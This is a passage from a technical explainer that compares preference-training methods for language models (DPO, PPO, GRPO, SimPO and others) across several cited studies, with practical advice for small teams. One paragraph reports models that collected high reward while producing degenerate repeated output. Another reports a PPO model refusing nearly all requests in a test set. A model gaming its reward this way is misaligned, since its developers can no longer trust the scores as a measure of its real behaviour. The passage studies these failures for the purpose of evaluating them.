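On some tests, most of the improvement comes from SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, on recalling information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then only to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. In a version of Olmo 3 trained with GRPO only on code, accuracy on a similar recall test dropped from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps. A team that cared mainly about recall would have gained little by continuing past SFT, and could have lost some accuracy.

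Every stage also needs upkeep. If a better base model comes out, a team with a three-stage recipe has to run all three again, and the old settings may not suit the new model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe had used for Llama 3.1. The data can also depend on earlier stages. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, its developers removed reinforcement learning prompts that the starting DPO model solved in more than five of eight attempts, so a new DPO model could require selecting prompts again.

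Specialist teachers make some updates easier. If only the coding data changes, a team can retrain the coding teacher and repeat the distillation without retraining the others. The team must then store and test several models, which makes sense for a company with a dozen skills to maintain but rarely for one with a single product.

### What carries over to a small team

A small team rarely needs to run the whole sequence, because it can start from a model that has already been through most of it. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 releases include the data, code and weights from each stage. A team can take the SFT weights and run DPO with its own preference pairs, or take the final model and add one short training stage.

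Two teams outside the institute have rerun these stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, ran DPO on the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B for one pass over the public pairs, using eight GPUs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) ran the institute's scripts for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on OLMo 2, with almost no changes to the reinforcement learning commands. Both were research projects, so they show that the recipes run elsewhere, but not how well the recipes would work for a product.

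The lesson about contrast takes little work to apply. OpenAI creates its example pairs by asking one model to answer each question twice, once as an extremely friendly agent and once as a terse one with no empathy. A team could do the same with its own policy by prompting a model to follow it in one answer and break it in the other. The team should also check how else the two answers differ. In OpenAI's sample pair, the friendly reply is several times longer and full of emoji, so the model could learn to be long-winded as well as friendly.

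Small teams can also copy how the Olmo 3 team chose between versions. Before the last training stage, the team kept two DPO models, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but seemed better when people tried it. It ran reinforcement learning on both, then compared the results on scores, answer length and another round of hands-on testing. Keeping a second version takes little more than disk space and lets a team go back if the next stage makes the product worse.

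## How much the choice of algorithm changes the result

Published recipes change the data along with the method, so several research groups have run controlled comparisons that start from the same model and change only the algorithm. They usually conclude that data and model size matter more than the algorithm. The evidence for data is good, but the evidence for size mostly shows that bigger models are better before any alignment. The comparisons also often disagree about which algorithm works best.

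### One task at four model sizes

Li compared eight algorithms on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using about 240 training runs and roughly $700 of GPU time. Li trained every model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, and the offline preference methods used pairs of model-generated responses, so no pair recorded a human judgment. The table shows the percentage of 1,319 test problems that each model answered correctly in the required format.

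| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

Li estimates that model size changes the score by about 50 points, the type of training by 10, online instead of offline training by 9, and the loss function by 1. Most of the effect of size was present before any of this training, when accuracy was 20% for the smallest model and 76% for the largest, so the 50-point estimate is of little use to a team that already knows what size of model it can afford to run. The 1-point estimate for the loss function looks too low, since DPO, IPO and KTO were 3 to 4 points apart at both 1.5B and 7B.

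SimPO ranked last at 1.5B but first at 7B. Only the 7B models used LoRA adapters, which might have caused the reversal. Li checked this by training the 3B model both with LoRA and in full. SFT came first and SimPO last either way, so size is the likelier cause. Full fine-tuning at 7B would have tested this directly, but the hardware couldn't handle it.

Formatting explains much of the reversal. Before training, the 3B model got the right number 63% of the time but gave it in the required format only 11% of the time. On a looser check that accepts other formats, DPO ranks first at 7B with 85.0% and SimPO ranks fourth of five with 81.0%. SimPO scores lower on the looser check than on the strict one, probably because the looser check uses the last number in the response and the model kept writing after its answer. Because of the seed bug, each 7B score effectively comes from one run. With 1,319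 problems, a score near 85% has a standard error of about one point, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO on the strict check is weak evidence that it performs better.

GRPO's lead at 1.5B is larger, at 9 points over DPO and nearly 4 over SFT, but it depends heavily on which version of GRPO a team runs. The version in the table clips each token separately. GSPO, which works on whole responses, reached only 39.6%, and another variant, CISPO, collapsed to 5.2%. Li tested both after only one pass over the data, but a collapse as severe as CISPO's matters more to a team than the few points between DPO and related methods.

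### Why the differences vanish on other tests

Among the 1.5B models, GRPO and SimPO differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K. Li then tested the same models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the spread across five methods shrank to 0.54 points. On three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense, the spread was 0.47 points. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant outside the training task.

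A simpler explanation is that training on grade-school math barely changed scores on the other tests, so the algorithms had little room to differ. Every trained model's average on the general benchmarks was within 0.3 points of the original model's. Results were similar at 7B, where the averages ranged from 68.4 to 69.1 and the original model scored 68.9.

SimPO ranked last on GSM8K but second on MATH, while GRPO ranked first on GSM8K but fourth on MATH. These changes in rank are within the noise, because a single MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest MATH scores. It is more useful for a deploying team to compare methods on the behavior it is training. A general benchmark can show whether training damaged other skills, but it is little help in judging which method trained the product best.

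### Whether the variants of DPO are really equivalent

Li trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, five times each on the 1.5B model. ORPO had the highest average at 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for the original DPO and 38.2% for SimPO. No variant was significantly better than the original, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

With 19 comparisons, some variant is likely to look better by luck, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. ORPO's 4.1-point lead had a p-value of 0.013, which didn't meet the stricter threshold.

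That threshold guards against false positives, but with five runs per variant it also misses real gains. Scores for the same variant typically varied by about 2 points from run to run, so a variant would have needed to beat DPO by nearly 6 points to pass. Twelve of the 20 variants had identical final training loss across all five seeds, which suggests that the seed bug affected these runs too.

The experiment shows that no variant is so much better than the others that a team could count on a gain from switching, though it doesn't show that the variants are equivalent.

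### SimPO's settings

Li did not run SimPO with its published default settings, although Li says the variants ran with theirs. The table compares Li's settings with those that Meng and colleagues, who developed SimPO, used for their own models.

| Setting | Li | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| γ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| γ/β | 5 | 0.12 to 0.8 |
| Pairs per batch | 8 | 128 |
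| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

To reach the target margin, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by γ/β. If γ/β is 5, a typical token in the chosen response would have to be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected response. At Meng and colleagues' settings, it would have to be only 1.1 to 2.2 times as probable.

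When the target gap is unreachable, the loss weights all pairs almost equally. SimPO weights each pair by σ(γ − β × gap), where the gap is the difference in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. With Li's settings, the weight is 0.62 for a pair with no gap and 0.60 for a pair with a gap of 1. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 over the same range. Li's runs therefore gave pairs the model had already learned almost as much weight as the others.

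Neither SimPO's poor results on small models nor its win at 7B is more than weak evidence of how the method performs with the settings its developers recommend. Fixed settings can favor one algorithm over another. Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differed between methods and tuned it separately for each. They warn that earlier work may have underrated some methods by tuning them too little.

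With that tuning, the loss function clearly affected chat performance. Meng and colleagues trained the same Mistral 7B model on the same preference pairs with each method and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO scored 21.5%, DPO 15.1%, KTO 13.1% and IPO 11.8%, while the model before preference training scored 8.4%. SimPO is their own method, and it scored almost the same as DPO on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. Still, a gap of several points between tuned methods is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate of 1 point for the loss function.

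### A comparison with tuning for every method

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tuned seventeen algorithms separately, trying three values each for the learning rate, the weight on the KL penalty, and one setting specific to the algorithm. They did over 3,500 runs, all on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful, harmless replies in dialogue. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge model preferred each trained model to the SFT model it started from.

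| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, trained online | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues report that the consistent top performers are IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of several responses it has generated. This overstates IPO's performance, which was no better than the SFT model's on dialogue.

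Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during training, so their DPO learned from the current model's responses, much as GRPO does. DPO's high score therefore doesn't apply to the usual offline version, and a team with a fixed set of preference pairs can't use this ranking to choose DPO over PPO.

The judge's errors also make the methods harder to tell apart. The researchers estimate that the judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that was truly better on 60% of prompts would win only 54% of comparisons. With 200 prompts, a win rate of 69% is also uncertain by about 6 points either way. The gap between the leading group and PPO on summaries is probably real, but the order within the group is not informative.

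Most of the best runs used the lowest learning rate in the search, so even lower rates might have done better. Some models got high rewards while giving the same output over and over, and one answered a request for a summary by repeating "increa" until it ran out of space. A team should therefore read some responses before trusting a ranking by reward.

### Data against algorithm

The most direct comparison between better data and a better algorithm uses an older generation of models. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and changed one part of the training at a time. The table shows average scores across tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

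| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 |
| DPO on the worst of 14 preference datasets | 51.5 |
| DPO on the best of them | 61.0 |
| PPO on the best dataset, 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO on the best dataset, 70B reward model | 62.8 |

The range across datasets is wide partly because there were 14 datasets and only two algorithms. A fairer comparison uses the five datasets on which Ivison and colleagues trained with both algorithms, and there the data still mattered far more. Changing the dataset moved the average by up to 6.3 points with either algorithm, while switching from DPO to PPO on the same dataset added 0.1 to 1.2 points.

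HelpSteer, a dataset of about 9,000 preference pairs, did as well as one with nearly 160,000. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a language model had given each response separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Labeling the pairs by the average of those scores worked slightly better than labeling the same responses by a single overall score. The worst dataset came from volunteers' votes on a public chatbot site. It cut the safety score from 92 to 58, apparently because the volunteers often preferred more toxic responses.

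PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points better at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. A product that answers factual questions might therefore have done better with DPO.

Improving the reward model also helped less than expected. When Ivison and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, the 70B model raised the average score by 10.3 points and the 13B model by 5.8. When they used the same reward models for PPO, the 70B model's gain was only 0.6 points larger. Most of that difference came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training on GSM8K prompts with a 70B reward model raised accuracy to 62%, so the larger reward model helped mainly on a narrow task with matching prompts.

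These figures are dated, since Llama 2 is no longer a likely choice for a new product. A newer study looked at what happens when a product's users differ from the people in its preference data, and it reached much the same conclusion about data.

### When the product differs from the preference data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. In their hardest case, models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summaries to human-written ones.

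| Method and training data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit data | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO on Reddit data | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO on Reddit data | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| PPO on Reddit data | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT on synthetic news data | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| DPO on synthetic news data | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| GRPO on synthetic news data | 87.2% | 80.2% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialize too much in their training domain and that GRPO avoids this. Their main evidence is that performance dropped 32 points from Reddit to news with DPO but only 4 with GRPO. However, the two methods scored almost the same on news. GRPO's drop was smaller because it did much worse on Reddit, which is no advantage for a product that serves both kinds of user. The pattern also did not hold on the other model they trained, OLMo 3 7B, where GRPO dropped about 8 points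 and DPO trained on Reddit data alone dropped at most 1.

New data made a much bigger difference than a new algorithm. A larger model summarized news articles to create synthetic preference pairs, with its summaries marked as chosen and the human-written ones as rejected. Training on these pairs raised DPO's win rate on news by 20 points, and plain SFT on the larger model's summaries did even better.

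Some of that gain comes from learning from a stronger model. To separate this from the effect of training on news articles, Karouzos and colleagues had the larger model summarize Reddit posts instead. DPO on those summaries reached 62.9% on news, only 5 points more than DPO on the original Reddit data, so most of the gain came from using news articles. A tenth of the synthetic news data worked about as well as all of it, so a team can try this without generating much data.

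The win rates probably exaggerate the improvement. The training pairs taught the model to prefer the larger model's style to that of human-written summaries, and the test then used a language model to choose between similar pairs. After training, about 10% of the model's summaries also used the same sequence of stock phrases, starting with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written ones. The judge didn't penalize this repetition, but a newspaper's readers might object to it.

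Changing the domain mattered much less when the tasks were more similar. Models trained on answers to engineering questions did about as well on cooking questions, although some explained how to roast a turkey as if it were an engineering problem. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style, models trained only on engineering lost 3 to 4 points. A general judge can miss style mismatches that a product's users would notice.

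### Safety, brevity and variety

A single win rate combines qualities that a team may want to weigh differently. Janiak, Moska and colleagues scored them separately in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025). They trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on a mixture of general and safety preferences. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, first on requests from the same dataset as the training data and then on two other sets.

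| Method | Training dataset | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, without safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The four trained methods look similar on requests like those in training, so a team that tests only on such requests might choose between them on other grounds. On DataAdvisor, whose requests are less familiar, ORPO answered nearly half of the harmful requests and DPO almost none. This gap is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that the choice of algorithm matters.

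Best-of-16 did badly even though it used the same reward model as PPO. The reward model evidently scored refusals higher, since PPO learned to refuse almost every request in DataAdvisor. But for most of these requests, the SFT model's 16 responses probably included no refusals, so best-of-16 had none to select.

The ranking of the algorithms changes with the criterion. DPO looks best for a team worried about harmful answers, but PPO looks better if short replies matter as well, because it struck the best balance between being brief and offering a harmless alternative when it refused. DPO and KTO gave the most factually accurate answers to unfamiliar general requests, though both were usually less concise than the SFT model.

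Even the safety ranking doesn't hold across experiments. Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B to refuse requests about cybercrime, then tested it on requests about violence. Responses were safe 76% of the time with KTO and 58% with DPO, reversing the order Janiak and colleagues found. Both groups drew on the same collection of safety data but prepared it differently. Janiak and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, whereas Karouzos and colleagues used pairs ranked by relative safety, in which both responses may be unsafe. The starting models also differed, so neither result shows that DPO or KTO is safer in general.

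DPO can also undo earlier safety training. After SFT on a larger model's responses, OLMo gave safe answers to 96% of the requests about violence. Adding DPO on pairs built from the same responses cut that to 63%. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop, and neither did DPO on Llama. A team that adds preference training to a safe model therefore has to repeat its safety tests afterward, even if the new data is about safety.

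Preference training usually makes a model's responses more alike. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where zero means no difference. After training on Reddit data, the score was 0.46 with SFT, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO. After training on the synthetic news data, the offline methods scored only 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. Little variety is fine, perhaps even welcome, in a news summary, but it would defeat the purpose of a tool that suggests ten different slogans.

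### Reading the conflicting rankings

PPO shows how far these studies disagree.

| Study | How DPO got its responses | PPO compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Stored | 0.7 points ahead on average |
| Spangher and colleagues | Generated during training | 10 to 11 points behind |
| Janiak and colleagues | Stored | More concise, but usually less safe |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Reddit to news | Stored | 46 points behind on Reddit, 2 ahead on news |

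The first two results may be compatible. PPO trained on responses generated during training in both comparisons, but DPO did so only in Spangher and colleagues' comparison, which used an online version. If these fresh responses are what helps, the choice of algorithm matters less than the source of its training data, but that needs to be tested in separate experiments.

The 46-point deficit on Reddit has a different explanation. The model won 60% of comparisons there after SFT but only 44% after PPO, so PPO made it worse at the task it was being trained on. Karouzos and colleagues partly blame PPO's instability, and a failed run doesn't show what PPO achieves when it works. Before comparing two methods, a team should check that each improved on the SFT model at the training task.

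DPO is a reasonable starting point for a team with suitable preference pairs. The next month's work is best spent getting better pairs rather than trying variants of DPO. The pairs should come from the kinds of requests the product receives, and the team should check what the people or models labeling them actually reward. A short search over learning rate and β is worthwhile for whichever method the team chooses.

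A second algorithm is worth trying when the first fails on something specific, such as refusing unfamiliar harmful requests or keeping answers short. The team should run that comparison on the model it plans to deploy. Trials on a smaller model take less compute, but based on Li's results, the team can't assume that the best method at 1.5 billion parameters will also be best at 7 billion. A few hundred prompts are also too few to confirm a difference of two or three points. If two methods are that close on everything the product needs, the team can pick the one that is easier to run.

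## Whether newly generated responses are worth the extra work

Several of those comparisons, including Li's, suggest that fresh responses help more than any particular loss function does. But it isn't obvious why they should help at all. Suppose a team fits a reward model to a file of preference pairs, samples new responses from its policy, and scores them with the reward model. No person has judged the new responses, and all of the reward model's information about the labelers' preferences came from the file. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the team can't learn anything more about the labelers this way.

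*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same preferences, reinforcement learning returns the same policy as DPO, after much more computation. Under that condition, the fitted reward equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), which for this reward is π, the policy DPO finds directly. The proof assumes that both methods optimize perfectly. In experiments that matched its other assumptions as closely as possible, the policies trained on fresh responses still performed much better.

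It is easy to explain why online training helps when the grader adds information missing from the existing preference data. Test suites, new human ratings, and public reward models trained on other people's comparisons all do this. Much of the published evidence for online training mixes this gain with the gain from fresh responses. A team should distinguish the two, because it can also get the first by using an outside grader to label pairs for ordinary DPO.

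### Probability on responses nobody compared

One explanation is that DPO is too loosely constrained. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* with three possible responses and one preference pair, in which the labeler chose A over B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
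| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives A and B the probabilities a and b, DPO's loss for this pair is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is zero, no matter how the policy divides the remaining probability between A and C. PPO's solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Because the reference model gives C zero probability, PPO can never produce C.

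Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. The best policy for a fitted reward model has an implicit reward equal to that model's reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so it also minimizes the DPO loss. Every PPO solution is therefore a DPO solution, including those that exploit a flaw in the reward model. The policy that favors C is a DPO solution but not a PPO solution.

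The second half of the proof depends on the reference model giving C zero probability, but a real language model gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference model gave C a probability of one in a million. With β at 0.1, PPO's optimum would also put 90% on C if the reward model scored C about 1.5 points above A. Such a score is consistent with the single preference pair, which doesn't include C. When every response has some probability, any policy that DPO might find is also PPO's optimum for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well.

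A weaker, practical point carries over to real models, which is that PPO's KL penalty reflects C once the policy starts to produce it, while DPO's loss doesn't. Xu and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the reference probabilities weren't zero. DPO raised the probability of one response from 11% to 23% even though it was missing from the data. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from shifting toward them.

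Their tests on Llama 2 7B show how much this might matter in practice and how much of the problem a team can fix without online training. The tests used pairs labeled for safety and helpfulness, and measured helpfulness relative to a published model trained on the same data.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from a general SFT model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
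| The same, without pairs where both responses were unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs where both were safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Extra SFT and cleaner training data closed most of the safety gap between DPO and PPO, but only PPO was both very safe and helpful. Newly generated responses alone can't explain this, because iterative DPO used them too.

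On competitive programming, the differences were larger. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the CodeContests problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO, and none after ordinary DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments. However, PPO had benefited from careful tuning. On the easiest problems in another programming test, an early version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes then raised it to 44.4%. DPO can therefore fail badly on code, but it might have done better with similar tuning.

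### The same pairs in a different order

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of using newly generated responses more directly. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model instead of people to label four public datasets. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on those labels. In the online runs, they fitted a second, smaller preference model to the same labels and used it to judge newly generated responses. Both sets of runs used IPO's loss.

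To account for over-optimization, Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. The online policies generally performed better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though the margin was small on two. Better tuning doesn't explain the online advantage, because they searched over settings only for the offline runs.

The online runs also used a wider range of responses. To test whether this explained their better results, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them. On three of the four datasets, this policy did barely better than one trained on the original offline data. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, so the pairs can be slightly out of date.

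Better responses didn't close the gap either. When both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy, which wrote very good ones, the offline policy improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked much better, probably because a pair teaches the policy most when it includes a response the policy might write. This can't be a general rule, since the Olmo 3 team got large gains from pairs written entirely by other models.

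The effect also depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. This suggests that stale pairs hurt training mainly through the rejected response. Lowering the probability of a response that the policy no longer writes may do little except shift probability unpredictably among other responses. In these experiments, the chosen responses also became less likely, especially in the offline runs.

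The offline policies learned to pick the preferred response in 60–70% of the training pairs and the online policies stayed at or below chance, but the online policies wrote better responses. A team monitoring DPO therefore can't rely on a rising score on this kind of test to show that the model's writing is improving.

The policies were T5 models, an older design, with at most 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as the models got larger, and it might be smaller for the models that teams use now.

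### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues think the main reason is different. They used Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, and started the reward model and the policy from the same SFT checkpoint. Then they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy with DPO on the best and the worst. They call this online DPO, but they generated all the pairs before training, so it is one round of iterative DPO.

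A single round of training on newly generated responses was enough to raise the win rate 10 to 12 points above that of DPO on the original pairs, and the gap stayed about the same with only a fraction of the data. For a policy already trained with DPO, a round on new responses helped more than a second pass over the original pairs, and it required no new human labels.

The experiments weaken several other explanations for the gap. Both kinds of training used the same loss and the same KL constraint, so neither can account for it. Adding prompts to nearly triple the generated data barely changed the result, so the quantity of data isn't the explanation either.

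Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy. Suppose labelers prefer summaries that mention how a story ended. A reward model only has to check whether the ending is there. A policy has to leave room for it from the first word, so the probability it gives each token must reflect everything that might follow. Many policies fit a given set of preference pairs, and most of them correspond to complicated, accidental preferences. Fitting a reward model first tends to find a simple preference, and the second stage then searches only among policies that satisfy it. This makes the search easier, even though the two stages add no information.

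The reward model was better than DPO's implicit reward at predicting preferences on held-out pairs and at picking the best of N summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways. When the task was to write a two-word summary, the extra round added only about 1 point. It added nothing when they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging by ROUGE-L is as hard as writing because it requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew the reference could copy it.

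Both results fit the prediction, but both also have more ordinary explanations. Two-word responses leave little room for improvement, and the ROUGE-L reward model did not have access to the reference summaries, so it may have graded poorly. The hypothesis also can't explain the results for Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs, which were labeled by the same preference model as the online run but still did worse. Most likely, a reward model that is easy to learn and up-to-date responses both help.

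### When either approach can win

If online training works because reward models are easier to fit, it should do worse when the reward model is the weaker part. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* which approach does better when a model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the right answer however much data it gets. For example, a LoRA adapter too small for the task would be a misspecified policy. The table assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, and "RLHF" means fitting a reward model and then training against it.

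| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best behavior** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better, even against online DPO | Either can win |

In the bottom right case, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well if the reward model and the policy are equally expressive, and online DPO can outperform both.

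If the reward model is correct, RLHF finds the best behavior that a limited policy can produce. DPO finds the policy whose implicit rewards best fit the labels, which may be a different policy. If the reward model is flawed, RLHF trains the policy toward the wrong target, while DPO avoids this problem because it trains directly on the labels.

Shi and colleagues confirmed the pattern on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model to its last block and output layer. These handicaps were deliberate and severe, so the experiment shows that the effects exist but not how often they determine which method does better in a real project.

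In theory, reward models have an advantage when data is limited. Suppose a response has d measurable features and only k of them affect people's preferences. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which a reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of preference pairs, while DPO's error can't shrink faster than d/n. The policy's target for the first token depends on what the reference model is likely to generate next, so a reward that depends on a few features turns into a target that depends on nearly all of them.

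The reward model's practical advantage over DPO is probably modest. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features matter. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 1.6 to 2.9 times as many pairs. The reward model's faster rate also requires a search for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are thousands to choose from. A practical version of the estimator has an error bound of √(k log d / n), which is no better than d/n at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO is proven. In the experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the reward model did predict preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially with fewer pairs.

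### What fresh responses add in chat

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison, *LIONs*, in which they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured its win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo on difficult user requests. They started their online runs from the model already trained on 10,000 stored pairs.

| Training after SFT | Win rate | Average on knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
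| None | 8.8% | 54.7 |
| 10,000 stored pairs | 12.7% | 55.3 |
| 100,000 stored pairs | 14.9% | 56.0 |
| 10,000 stored, then 1,000 new | 12.7% | 55.3 |
| 10,000 stored, then 5,000 new | 13.4% | 55.3 |
| 10,000 stored, then 10,000 new | 14.6% | 55.3 |

Adding 10,000 newly generated pairs improved chat performance nearly as much as adding 90,000 stored ones. But a separately trained ranking model had labeled the new pairs, so some of the gain may have come from that model's training data. The new pairs did not improve scores on the knowledge tests. As Yu and colleagues point out, a model is unlikely to acquire new knowledge from its own responses.

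Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of fresh responses. Their offline and online runs all started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same sources of labels, a public reward model for chat and an answer checker for math. The runs differed in how often the copy of the model that generated responses received the latest weights, which was every few training steps for semi-online DPO.

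| Method | Generator updated | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9 | not run | not run |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 5 steps | not run | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
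| GRPO | every step | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Newly generated responses added about 22 points on AlpacaEval and 5 on math, which is the best evidence that they are worth the extra work. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less, and each scored higher on one of the two chat tests, which were both judged by GPT-4o.

When an answer checker supplied the labels, DPO on regularly refreshed pairs matched GRPO on math, so DPO can work on tasks with correct answers. This result also casts doubt on extending Xu and colleagues' programming results to all such tasks.

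Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) got a different ranking in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They ran DPO, PPO and GRPO with the same reward model and about 7,500 real user prompts. Their version of DPO also used pairs sampled from the policy. The table shows average scores on three chat benchmarks for models that answer without reasoning first.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
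| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |

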